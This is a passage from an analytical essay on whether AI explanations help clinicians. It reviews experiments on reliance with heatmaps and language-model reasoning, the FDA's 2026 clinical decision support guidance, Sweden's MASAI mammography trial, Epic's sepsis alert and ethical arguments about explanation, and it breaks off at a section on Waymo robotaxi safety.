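The biased model made clinicians 11.3 percentage points less accurate than they were without AI. Heatmaps recovered about two of those points, which could be chance (95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). A modest benefit is still possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

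The fault was visible in the heatmaps, some of which highlighted features unrelated to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use such a map, a doctor has to notice that the bright area is bone, work out that the model may be responding to the patient's age, and give its rating less weight. Researchers who used saliency maps to find shortcuts in X-ray networks could compare many images and run tests on them, but a doctor has one patient's image and little time. Sarah Jabbour told the university that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

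The experiment used written cases, and the clinicians had only six chances to learn how the models behaved. Doctors who worked with a faulty system for months might learn to distrust it. But a fault in a real system could be much harder to spot than a bias toward diagnosing pneumonia in very old patients.

### Better judgement or more agreement

Clinicians who used the accurate model did slightly better with heatmaps than without. That could mean that the heatmaps improved their judgement, but the same result can appear when an explanation only makes advice more persuasive. For a yes-or-no decision, the share of correct decisions is:

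correct decisions = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Here a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, r is the share of right advice the doctor follows, and w is the share of wrong advice the doctor follows. Suppose r is 70%, w is 40%, and an explanation raises both by 10 percentage points.

| | AI right in 80% of cases | AI right in 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 68% correct | 64% correct |
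| With an explanation | 74% correct | 62% correct |

In the first column, the explanation improves the doctor's results by 6 points, even though the doctor rejects 50% of the wrong advice instead of 60%. In general, if an explanation raises r and w by the same amount d, the share of correct decisions changes by (2a − 1) × d. Any explanation that makes people follow the AI more often will therefore look useful as long as the AI is right more than half the time. If the system then moves to a hospital where a shortcut it relies on no longer works, the same explanation does harm.

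In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of AI advice and by 3.8 points with another. When the advice was wrong, however, participants in one comparison overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one. The effect of explanations did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the results do not show, according to the paper, that explanations helped people tell the two apart. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, according to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026).

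A fair test of explanations must therefore include wrong advice and report those results separately. Few medical studies come close to doing this. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a systematic review, found that only two of 20 studies gave users explanations. None checked whether users understood the explanations or changed a decision because of them.

### Experiments with specialists

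Some studies with specialists are more encouraging. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on melanomas and on moles, was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

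Dermatologists had annotated the training images, so the system could name the features that doctors look for in a melanoma and mark where they appeared. Orgad and colleagues think a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels were active, and these explanations come closer to meeting that need. But the dermatologists saw the explanations when they looked at the same 16 images again, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

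A study of 35 neurosurgeons used a similar sequence with saliency maps and found a smaller effect. The surgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a saliency map was added, but the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports these figures and rated only eight (15.7%) of the studies it covered as having a low risk of bias.

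The largest benefit appeared in an experiment with a language model. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, all with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others received advice in one of three formats from GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken.

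| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant, and it was significantly larger than the gain from a diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's mistakes. Their data provide limited support for this conclusion, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis.

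Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right about one more case in 20 when it reasoned step by step. The radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. That comparison excluded the cases in which AI support made the most difference, so it may understate the benefit.

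Results from people without medical training are a poor guide to what doctors would do. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) paid 4,302 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. AI explanations improved their performance. This finding is useful for patients who want to read their own reports, but lay readers can learn from an explanation what a radiologist already knows.

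### People who ignore good advice

People can also rely on AI too little. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. They gave their own answer, saw the answer of an AI that was right 86% of the time, and could then change theirs. They earned extra money for each correct answer.

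The participants were right 55.5% of the time without AI and 53.9% with it. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their first answer 72% of the time. If they had always accepted the AI's answer, they would have been right about 86% of the time.

Studies of AI advice often ask people to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, because the right answer is known and most people are bad at the task. In one widely used collection, half the reviews are real and half were written by people who knew only the hotel's name and website. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) cites earlier work in which people classified at most 62% of these reviews correctly and a simple model about 87%. Doctors usually know more about their task than these participants did about theirs, and sometimes more than the AI does, so such experiments may exaggerate how much doctors would gain by deferring to AI.

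*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), a study of professional recruiters, is often cited as proof that better AI makes people careless. Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to judge 44 job applications each on the applicants' mathematical ability, for which he had real test scores. He randomly assigned each recruiter AI advice of varying quality or no advice, and told those who received advice roughly how accurate it was. The table gives his estimates for the main part of the task.

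| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Almost 100% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% system were one point more accurate than those with the 85% system, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). They also did better on a second measure, which accounted for their confidence as well as their accuracy, but that result was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). The difference in time was much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% system spent longer studying the applications, while those with the 85% system spent no more time than recruiters without AI.

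Contrary to the usual reading, Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, concludes that the recruiters overrode the 85% system too often or in the wrong cases, since it would have done about 10 points better without them. Collins also points out that the instructions praised the two systems in different words, which makes it hard to know what the recruiters were responding to. None of them saw an explanation of the advice, so the study is evidence about how much attention people pay to AI advice, and only indirectly about whether explanations would help.

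### Why explanations may fail to expose mistakes

People may treat a fluent explanation as a sign that the system is competent, even if they don't check its reasoning. This would explain why explanations can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. It is also consistent with the GPT-4 experiment, where radiologists who saw a ranked list of diagnoses, each with a short justification, followed a wrong first choice at least twice as often as they followed a wrong single diagnosis shown without an explanation.

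*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants who reported relying more on the AI made more use of its explanations, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. These are correlations, and people who already trust a system may be more willing to read what it produces.

Another possible reason is that people do not examine the explanation at all. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* tracked where intensive-care doctors looked as they treated simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors paid more attention to unsafe AI recommendations than to safe ones, but they did not pay more attention to the explanations for the unsafe ones. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong and looked elsewhere to resolve it. Experienced doctors may reasonably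 prefer the patient's chart to the AI's explanation.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that the explanations are inadequate. A heatmap shows only where the model found something important, so the doctor has to guess what it found and will tend to assume that the model used what a doctor would have used. The map can therefore give false reassurance even when it highlights a sensible area.

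Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that doctors should not depend on current explanation methods for decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough testing, including on data from other hospitals, as a more direct way to make systems safe. They still consider explanations useful for developing and auditing a model, where people can study its behaviour across many cases.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* argues for explanations using the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Examining the model showed that a visit from a priest was a strong sign that the patient would soon die. If a hospital changed how it arranged religious visits, the predictions could become wrong and lead staff to act too late or treat patients unnecessarily. The example is a good reason for clinicians to examine a model before a hospital adopts it, which is a use of explanations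 that Ghassemi and colleagues accept. It does not show that a doctor at the bedside would catch the problem.

Buijsman, who uses the evidence on reliance in a wider philosophical argument for explainability, replies differently. In several experiments, people who saw feature attributions or counterfactuals became no better at predicting the system's outputs. He infers that these methods gave people no real understanding, so we can learn little from the experiments about what good explanations could do. His reply defends explanation in principle but also supports the complaint about current methods. Chanda and colleagues' results with dermatologists are a better answer to Ghassemi and colleagues, because the explanations named medical features instead of only marking an area.

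### Remedies that researchers have tested

One way to keep people from accepting advice without thinking is to make them think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of doing this, including asking people to decide before they saw the AI's answer. Overreliance was lower than with ordinary explanations, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Deciding first also has a drawback when the AI is much better than the person. Participants in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues decided first and then mostly refused to change their minds.

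Explanations work better when they make an answer easy to check. Buijsman cites two studies of explanations designed for this purpose, and both found less overreliance and better overall performance. A route drawn through a maze is one such explanation, since anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. Few medical explanations can be checked so directly. A list of the signs of melanoma is easier to check than a heatmap, because a dermatologist can look for each sign in the image.

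The effect of explanations can also depend on what people would see without them. In a 2024 experiment by Spatola, also described by Buijsman, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers with or without explanations. Those who got answers alone relied on it more, and kept doing so after it became less accurate. This conflicts with the studies in which explanations increased reliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support, which would account for some of the disagreement.

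Warnings and displays of uncertainty have had mixed results. An experiment with 400 online participants, which *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also summarises, tested three changes to a language model's answers:

- a permanent warning not to rely on them too much;
- highlighting of the words the model was unsure about; and
- advice that implied the answer without stating it.

Each approach reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after making a poor decision about whether to follow the AI.

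More specific cues look more promising. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *Dissenting Explanations* used 20 hotel reviews, eight of which the model had classified wrongly, and showed some participants an argument for the opposite answer. Seeing that argument reduced overreliance without lowering their overall accuracy. A medical version could show a doctor the best case against the suggested diagnosis, but it would take longer to read.

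Telling people how often a model is right may help them more than showing them a heatmap. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier experiment on hotel reviews and found that people who knew the model's accuracy were better at telling when to follow it than people who saw a heatmap. But people can respond too weakly to accuracy figures. In a 2019 experiment that Buijsman describes, participants told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and those told it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time.

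A hospital can also use the model's uncertainty to decide who reads an image, instead of asking doctors to interpret that uncertainty themselves. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* studied chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The model was often more accurate than doctors on the images they were unsure about, while doctors did better on those where the model's uncertainty was high. A strategy in which the model read each image first and passed the uncertain ones to doctors did better than either alone. Nobody has to understand the model for this to work, but its uncertainty has to indicate when it may be wrong. A network that relies on a shortcut could give a wrong answer with high confidence, and no doctor would then see the image.

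### The US exemption for software that doctors can check

US law gives software makers a reason to show that doctors can review the basis of AI advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software for health professionals from the legal definition of a device, so the FDA does not review it before sale. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on which software qualifies. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria:

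1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations for a decision about a patient.

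The first criterion rules out any system that reads X-rays, brain scans or photographs of moles, however good its explanations are. The fourth matters for software that uses facts from a patient's record, for example to suggest treatments for kidney disease.

The FDA (2026) recommends that developers trying to meet the fourth criterion state who the software is for and what information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm and what data they used. For each patient, the software should provide the relevant facts and point out any missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or its owner keeps the details secret.

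The guidance does not require an interpretable model, and it lists machine learning among the methods that a developer might describe in general terms. However, one of its examples, a program that suggests what to do after a mammogram, falls short. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases but did not adequately disclose its inputs, give enough detail about the data or identify the main variables behind each recommendation. The developer of an opaque model could try to identify those variables with feature attribution, but would face the same problems as a lender that uses it to explain a refusal.

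The FDA takes automation bias into account by applying its device rules to software for urgent decisions, since a doctor in a hurry cannot review the reasons for a recommendation. It does not intend to enforce those rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. It would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, and it also treats a program that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device. But having time to think may not be enough, since the biased model in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment misled clinicians who were answering a survey rather than treating an emergency.

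The FDA published its new guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a minor correction on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that it replaced a 2022 version that had drawn criticism. Among the law firm analyses, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, while McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) emphasises that more products can reach the market without FDA review.

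Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The GPT-4 experiment suggests that showing doctors a list instead would not necessarily keep them from accepting advice too readily, since radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came at the top of a ranked list.

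A more serious weakness is that the fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do, so a developer does not have to show that doctors who review the reasons catch mistakes. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test usability. An experiment that mixes wrong advice with right advice, as Jabbour and colleagues' did, would provide much better evidence.

The evidence somewhat better supports another part of the guidance, which asks developers to describe their test results and any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable. A doctor could easily use a warning that a model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80. The developer must measure the model's errors by age to give that warning.

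## Breast cancer screening: deployment on trial results without explanation

A health service that cannot rely on doctors to catch an AI system's mistakes can measure how patients fare when doctors use the system. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers in Sweden did this for breast cancer screening by randomly assigning more than 100,000 women to be screened with or without the help of a deep network. The network is too complex for anyone to follow, and its manufacturer does not share the code. The trial is the strongest medical case for using such a network on the basis of results alone, but philosophers disagree about whether good results are enough.

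### How the network's score divided the reading

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The second reading finds some cancers that the first misses. But radiologists are scarce, and screening finds cancer in only about five women in a thousand. The Swedish researchers wanted to reserve the second reading for the women most likely to need it.

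In the trial reported by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had set the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations would get each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1–9, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without the program.

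Radiologists in the AI group could see the score as they read each mammogram. If the score was 8 or more, they could also switch on marks around suspicious spots after first studying the image without them. The researchers told them to call back women with scores in the top 1% for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Like a saliency map, a mark showed the radiologist where to look but not why the network had flagged the spot.

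Some proposed designs hide the network's output until radiologists have made their own judgement, so that it cannot sway them. Lång and colleagues instead tried to use this influence. They expected that radiologists who knew an image's risk level would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

The table shows the results for the AI group among the first 80,000 women in the trial. It leaves out 306 women for whom the program gave no score.

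| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | About 210 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | About 14 |

The 490 women in the top 1% of scores had more than half of the cancers (136 of 244). This may be partly because radiologists looked harder at images with high scores, but the differences are too large for that to be the main reason.

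### Cancers found and false alarms

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports what radiologists found at screening in the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds data on the cancers that appeared later.

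| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and only seven more false positives. The difference in cancers found is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). Lång and colleagues did not time the readings, but they estimate that, at 50 examinations an hour, the procedure would have saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work on the first 80,000 women.

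Finding more cancers is not always good for patients. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. Detecting them is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary surgery. The evidence from the trial is mostly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Detections of the lowest grade of the main in situ type, which is the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive, so some overdiagnosis remains possible.

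### Cancers that appeared between screenings

An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. These cancers are often aggressive, so a good screening programme should have few. The trial's main purpose was to check that using AI did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, a limit the researchers set in advance.

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore narrowly ruled out a 20% increase but did not establish a reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces publicity text from The Lancet, states that AI reduces these diagnoses by 12% and does not mention that the difference could be due to chance. A position paper by an expert panel, *European Cancer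 Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the reduction non-significant. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the aggressive types (43 against 59). These figures are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

Sensitivity gives better evidence of an improvement, because the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.03). It is the share of known cancers that screening found:

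sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity can rise even if no woman benefits. Suppose all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and AI had prevented no interval cancers. Sensitivity in the AI group would still have been 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4%, which is most of the way from 73.8% to 80.5%.

Counting both kinds, the AI group had 420 cancers and the other group had 355. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one trial in 50. Radiologists with AI were therefore probably finding some cancers earlier, finding some that would never have caused harm, or both. If they were mostly finding cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer at its next screening. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces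 workload* that the team plans to study this.

### What the trial did not test

At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial does not show that the network could safely read alone. The radiologists often overruled it, calling back only 38.9% of the women in the top 1% of scores despite the instruction to call back all but the obvious false alarms. If the network had automatically called back everyone in that group, about 400 more women would have had further tests. A modelling study, *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, also estimates that AI reading alone would cause many more false positives than two radiologists, though it would miss fewer cancers (85 against 144).

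The trial tested one version of one program at one reading centre with one make of X-ray machine, and most of the radiologists had more than five years' experience. The pneumonia networks that Zech and colleagues studied did worse at some new hospitals, and a mammography network could too. Transpara's developers reduced that risk by using images from more than ten countries and several makes of machine.

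The gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. But the researchers did not record ethnicity, so they could not check whether the procedure missed more cancers in some ethnic groups than in others. Amsterdam had done a similar check on its own system, comparing wrongful flags by nationality.

The long-term effects are also unknown. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely on the network too much if they keep hearing that it is safe. The manufacturer will also update the program, so the team is storing the trial's mammograms to run new versions on them and compare the scores with the women's outcomes. This would reveal a version that scores cancers badly, but not a change in how radiologists respond to the scores.

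Finally, the trial tested the scores, the marks and the new division of labour together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A better explanation of the scores might have improved the results further, or it might have made radiologists too willing to agree with the AI.

### Larger programmes and newer trials

Results from other countries suggest that the benefit is not limited to southern Sweden. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives figures for two of them. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women in both groups. In Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither study was randomised, so other differences between the groups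 may account for some of the gain.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, which describes the GEMINI study, cautions that the benefits of AI depend on the program and on how a clinic uses it. It also notes that some clinics in the United States and Hungary already use AI. Many Swedish regions had started to introduce it by the time the final MASAI results came out, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Ireland's health service is considering it too, The Irish Times reported in *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026).

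The UK started a much larger trial, EDITH, in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026) and will test whether AI can replace one of the two human readers (The New Statesman, Ghana, *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection*, 2026). At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram, and the National Health Service will change its procedure only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as the current method (张, Xinhua, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, 2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists (*'Real potential but not a quick fix'*).

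### A sepsis alert that spread before outside testing

Hospitals do not always wait for such evidence. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis alert before independent researchers had properly tested it. Epic, a large supplier of electronic patient records, had built the alert into its software. The alert used a form of logistic regression rather than deep learning, so it was opaque mainly because Epic kept the details secret.

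Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. At the threshold the hospital used, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, so it missed two-thirds of the cases. It raised an alert in 18% of stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76–0.83 that Epic had reported.

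The study measured the alert's accuracy at one hospital system, not whether patients there came to harm. Still, the model performed badly despite being a simple type, and explaining each alert would not have exposed its main problem, the 1,709 cases it missed. Those cases produced no alert to explain, so exposing the problem required counting them.

Mammography has a similar history. Lång and colleagues describe an older kind of software that also marked suspicious spots. After clinics adopted it, they detected more in situ cancers but did not detect more invasive cancers, and false positives and costs rose. A standard based on results can therefore be strict. It would have kept both this software and the sepsis alert out of routine use until someone had tested them properly.

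### The case for judging by results

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London compares opaque AI systems with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. They were right to prescribe both, because the drugs worked. London concludes that where medicine lacks a good theory of causes, putting explanation ahead of accuracy can harm patients, because a less accurate system misses more illness and sends more people for needless tests.

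MASAI tested AI-supported screening much like a new drug. The researchers assigned women at random, chose the main outcome in advance and could have stopped the trial if radiologists with AI had found only three cancers per 1,000 women. But a tablet has the same ingredients in every hospital, while a network's output depends on the machine that took the image, and an update can change the network itself. The comparison with drugs therefore supports approving a particular version for a particular procedure, rather than AI for mammograms in general, and asking for new evidence when either the version or the procedure changes.

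London's argument is also stronger for screening than for lending. Biopsies show which of the women called back have cancer, and many missed cancers are diagnosed within a few years. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it cannot directly count its mistaken refusals.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, argue that people are justified in believing a system's outputs if a reliable process produces them. In their sense, reliability depends on accuracy in tests, on how experts designed and maintained the system, and on whether its outputs are a sensible basis for the decision. Buijsman gives the example of a program that scores criminality from photographs of faces. Even if it did well in a technical test, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

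Experts can reject that program once they know its input. A mammogram is a suitable input, but the network might respond to the wrong thing in it, as the COVID-19 networks did with left-right markers. The trial largely removes this concern for the hospitals it covered, because biopsies confirmed that the network led radiologists to real tumours, whatever it was responding to. The network might not do so with mammograms from another make of machine.

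Krishnan suggests that a doctor needs to know only which features an opaque model considered in order to combine its output with her own judgement. Buijsman doubts that this would help, since seeing such features barely improved people's decisions in experiments. In MASAI, radiologists combined the model's scores with their own reading and did well without a list of features. This supports Krishnan's general view that people can use an opaque model well, though not her particular solution. The trial gives less support to her argument that measuring outcomes is enough to detect discrimination, because that requires counting errors by group and the trial collected no data on ethnicity.

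### Judging the doctor and the network together

Buijsman argues that people who care only about results should still often want explanations. An accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because the person using it may ignore good advice or accept bad advice. Institutions also need to correct a system's mistakes, which is harder if nobody knows why it made them.

MASAI answers the first point well, because it measured the results of radiologists and the network working together. Buijsman accepts that nobody can object to an opaque system on the basis of results if it leads to better ones despite these difficulties. He thinks this will be hard to achieve when people have to either follow an AI's output or openly disagree with it. The radiologists in MASAI faced roughly that choice, at least for the highest scores, and the results were good.

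The second point is stronger. When a woman develops an interval cancer, radiologists can re-examine her old mammogram and judge whether the tumour was visible, as the MASAI team is doing. But they cannot find out why the network gave her a low score. The manufacturer can add such images to the training data, retrain the network and test it again, which may work without any explanation. Buijsman acknowledges that precise repairs are difficult even with an explanation, since developers have few ways to change a network other than retraining it.

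His proposal is that people must be able to explain the decision, even if they cannot explain the model. He therefore wants to avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the final decision, and gives examples of better roles for AI:

- A system for suspected sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and further tests, and the doctor then decides on the basis of the test results.
- A health insurer's system pays straightforward claims automatically and passes the rest to employees, who see no AI advice and can give their own reasons for any rejection.

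His third example is ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study of breast screening, in which one radiologist and an AI system read each mammogram independently. Buijsman writes that a warning from either led to further tests. Hernström and colleagues describe an extra step, in which two radiologists discussed the images the AI had flagged and could see its findings, so the final decision was less independent of the AI than he suggests. The method found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, compared with 29% more in MASAI, where radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The two studies used different AI systems, so the comparison is not a fair one, but it gives no reason to think that keeping the AI's output separate produces better results.

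MASAI meets Buijsman's requirement when a radiologist calls a woman back, because the radiologist can show her the suspicious area and a biopsy then settles the diagnosis without the network. It meets the requirement less well when a woman is not called back. A radiologist can still say that the image looked normal, but if the woman later develops cancer, she may ask why only one person looked at it. Only one person did because her score was below 10, and nobody can explain why she got that score.

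The comparison with the insurer also fails here, because the insurer's system makes only decisions that claimants welcome, while in screening a mistaken all-clear can be the most dangerous result. In earlier studies of the same version of Transpara, 55% of interval cancers had scores below 10, so only one radiologist would have read those mammograms under the MASAI procedure.

### Duties to explain that good results do not remove

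Some philosophers hold that people would deserve explanations even if a system's results were perfect. Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people need explanations to defend their own interests. They need to understand the rules in order to plan their lives around them, and they need to know what went wrong in order to hold someone to account.

The need to plan hardly applies to screening. An explanation can help a borrower decide which debt to pay off, but a woman cannot do anything to earn a better reading, and she and the health service both want a correct one. The need for accountability does apply, because a woman whose cancer the programme missed may want to know whether someone was at fault. The trial's figures show that the procedure was reasonable, but not whether anyone handled her mammogram properly. To find out, she needs her score, the radiologist's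 notes and a second look at the image, and a hospital can provide all three without explaining the network.

Berman Chan (2023) argues that respect for patients' dignity and autonomy requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. MASAI does not conflict with this requirement, since the diagnosis came from a biopsy. A network that diagnosed cancer and recommended treatment by itself would conflict with it, however good its results were.

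Seth Lazar (2024) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that AI systems give some people new power over others, and that in a democracy those who hold power must have proper authority and use it through legitimate procedures, as well as for good ends. No trial can refute this argument, because it does not depend on results. But a screening score involves much less power than a welfare investigation or a parole decision. Women can decline screening, and invitation letters and text messages told them about the trial. Only 172 of 106,106 chose not to take part, although people often accept the default.

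Lazar's argument applies more directly to the health authorities that decide whether every woman's mammogram needs two human readers. Lång told Lund University that starting is fairly easy, since a region in principle only has to connect the software to its existing computer systems. Epic's sepsis alert was easy to introduce for the same reason. An authority that adopts screening software should be able to tell the public which version it uses, what evidence supports it, how many cancers it misses and who can stop its use. Buijsman points out that people can use such information to challenge a system as a whole, even when nobody can explain its individual outputs.

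## Robotaxis: judging safety by counting crashes

In the Swedish screening trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless taxis, so no person approves a decision to brake or turn before the car acts. These decisions depend on deep networks that nobody can fully explain. The main evidence that the cars are safe is a count of their crashes over hundreds of millions of miles.

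### What the networks do and what surrounds them

A Waymo car carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Neural networks use the readings to identify nearby road users, signs and lanes, predict what each road user will do next, and propose a path for the car. Nobody can trace exactly why a network predicts that a particular cyclist will turn, but engineers can record each stage's output, such as "stopped school bus" or a predicted route. This makes the system easier to investigate than a single network that turns pixels directly into a score.

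Waymo adds safeguards around the networks. Separate software checks a proposed path before the car follows it, and the car has backup steering and braking. Waymo tests each new version against set criteria before release. It also maintains a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable. In unusual situations, the car can send a question to a remote human assistant, who supplies information but does not steer.

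### The miles needed to prove a low death rate

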